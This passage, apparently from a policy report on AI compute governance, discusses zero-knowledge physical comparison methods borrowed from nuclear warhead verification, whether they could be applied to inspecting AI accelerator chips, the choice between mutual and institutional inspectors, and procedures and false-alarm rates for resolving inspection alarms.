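The proof uses detectors in which neutrons leave bubbles that add up from one exposure to the next. Suppose a detector would collect 1,200 bubbles with nothing in the beam and 400 with the reference warhead in it. The owner secretly loads that detector with 800 bubbles before the inspection. If the inspected object matches the reference, it adds about 400 and the detector ends at 1,200, like all the others. The inspector sees a flat image and learns nothing about the warhead's design. If a fake lets through 500, the detector ends at 1,300 and the inspector can see the difference.

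An owner might try to cheat by loading the detectors to match the fake. The inspector therefore randomly chooses which set of loaded detectors goes behind the reference and which goes behind the object under test. With one object and one reference, a cheating owner has a 50% chance of passing each round. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) tested the principle with 5 cm cubes of aluminium and steel, hidden under a hood in front of seven detectors. A matching pattern of cubes gave a flat result, and three of the four altered patterns stood out clearly. In the fourth, an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, and the result had a 1.3% probability of arising from noise alone. An inspector who allowed a false-alarm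 rate of 5% would have rejected that object, while one who allowed only 1% would have passed it. Repeating the measurement would better distinguish altered patterns from matching ones, because random noise averages out.

### Would this work for chip images?

None of these experiments involved a chip. The comparison could in principle also work for a simple X-ray shadow image of an accelerator package, because X-ray film adds up exposures too. The owner would expose the film beforehand to the negative of the reference image, and a matching package would then turn the film a uniform grey.

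Alignment would be much harder than with the cubes. A package contains thousands of contacts a fraction of a millimetre apart. If the package sat slightly to one side of the reference position, every contact would leave a bright edge and a dark edge. These edges would raise a false alarm and show the inspector the layout the method was supposed to hide. Ordinary differences between genuine units, such as small voids in the solder, would have the same effect.

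The physical method doesn't work for CT or for the synchrotron scans that resolve circuits, because the image doesn't exist until a computer calculates it. The parties would need an information barrier around that computer, and the computer's own chips would be as hard to verify as the accelerator. Harack suggests a neutral data centre, overseen by both sides, for checking private data about AI work. The parties could also keep an image-comparison computer there under joint guard, although Harack doesn't propose this.

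Mathematical proofs might help keep secret the design file that inspectors compare with the image. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) is part of research on proving facts about a circuit design without revealing it. These proofs are only about the file, so somebody would still have to show that the physical chip matches it.

Choosing a reference accelerator is also harder than choosing a reference warhead. A fake warhead would weaken its owner's defences, but an accelerator with a hidden extra circuit can still work normally. Taking the reference at random from the owner's busiest cluster would therefore show that it works, but little about whether it has been altered.

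In many inspections, the chip's appearance isn't much of a secret. Anyone who can buy an H100 can X-ray it or take it apart, so its maker loses little when an inspector images another one. The case for an information barrier is stronger for chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, and for the details of a cluster's layout. These methods come from nuclear disarmament, but Kowitt and colleagues note that even there, no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of another's warheads under a treaty. Counting missiles and watching gates have a much longer record.

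### Who should do the inspecting

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for patterns in 99 verification mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with many members, an institution supplied the inspectors in 47% of cases, about ten times the share in two-party treaties. These institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

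The figures come from a two-day research event and show what negotiators chose, not what worked best. Institutional inspectors were not in the majority even in the larger treaties. The study's practical argument is more convincing. Two states can organise mutual visits, but this is difficult across hundreds of pairs of states. A violator will also find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated.

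The Uppsala researchers recommend creating a new organisation for a multilateral AI treaty rather than giving the IAEA extra duties. The new organisation would work with industry, as the OPCW does, and rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with site visits as a backup. Recruitment would be difficult because senior machine-learning engineers can earn $500,000 to $3 million a year. But most hardware inspection work is testing servers, checking seals and comparing records, which technicians can learn. A small group of specialists could handle the difficult cases.

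Export controls need a different arrangement, because one government sets the rules. Avellar suggests that accredited auditors could take over some inspections from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has a small budget. To keep the auditors independent of the companies they check, the Bureau could assign them and supply the random sample itself.

### How to settle an alarm

The parties should agree on the test, including the threshold for an alarm, before anyone uses it. Kowitt and colleagues want negotiators to set the measuring time and the statistical criterion in advance. Otherwise the owner can blame any failure on the method, and the inspector can keep testing until something fails.

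For the six flagged servers at the example site, the inspectors could first repeat the test with another instrument, then look for an explanation in the repair log and the manufacturer's records. They could seal any server whose result remained unexplained and scan its accelerators. At the prices assumed above, scanning all six servers would cost about $28,000, far less than scanning 299 at random. It would also focus the expensive work on servers that inspectors already have a reason to suspect.

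The IAEA's methods suggest also comparing an alarm with evidence from outside the site. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that the agency checks what a state declares, what inspectors measure and what other sources report against one another. A similar system for AI could start with a confidential inventory of the chips, processors, memory and network equipment at each data centre. Krawec thinks this would be hard to introduce soon because it needs a central body with the power to demand the inventories.

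The IAEA's early inspections in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect the country's secret nuclear programme. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but all of them replaced weaker ones, some of which had missed undeclared sites.

Someone must also have the authority to act when an alarm remains unexplained. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say states have historically avoided demanding a challenge inspection, which is a special visit to a suspected violator, when the suspect had a powerful ally. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger such a visit automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation.

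Automatic triggers would make the false-alarm rate even more important. If 1,000 large data centres each produced one false trigger a month, inspectors would have to make 12,000 visits a year, four times the number of verification activities the IAEA carries out. One false trigger per site every two years would mean 500 visits a year. It would be sensible to measure the monitoring system's false-alarm rate in a trial period before letting it trigger inspections.
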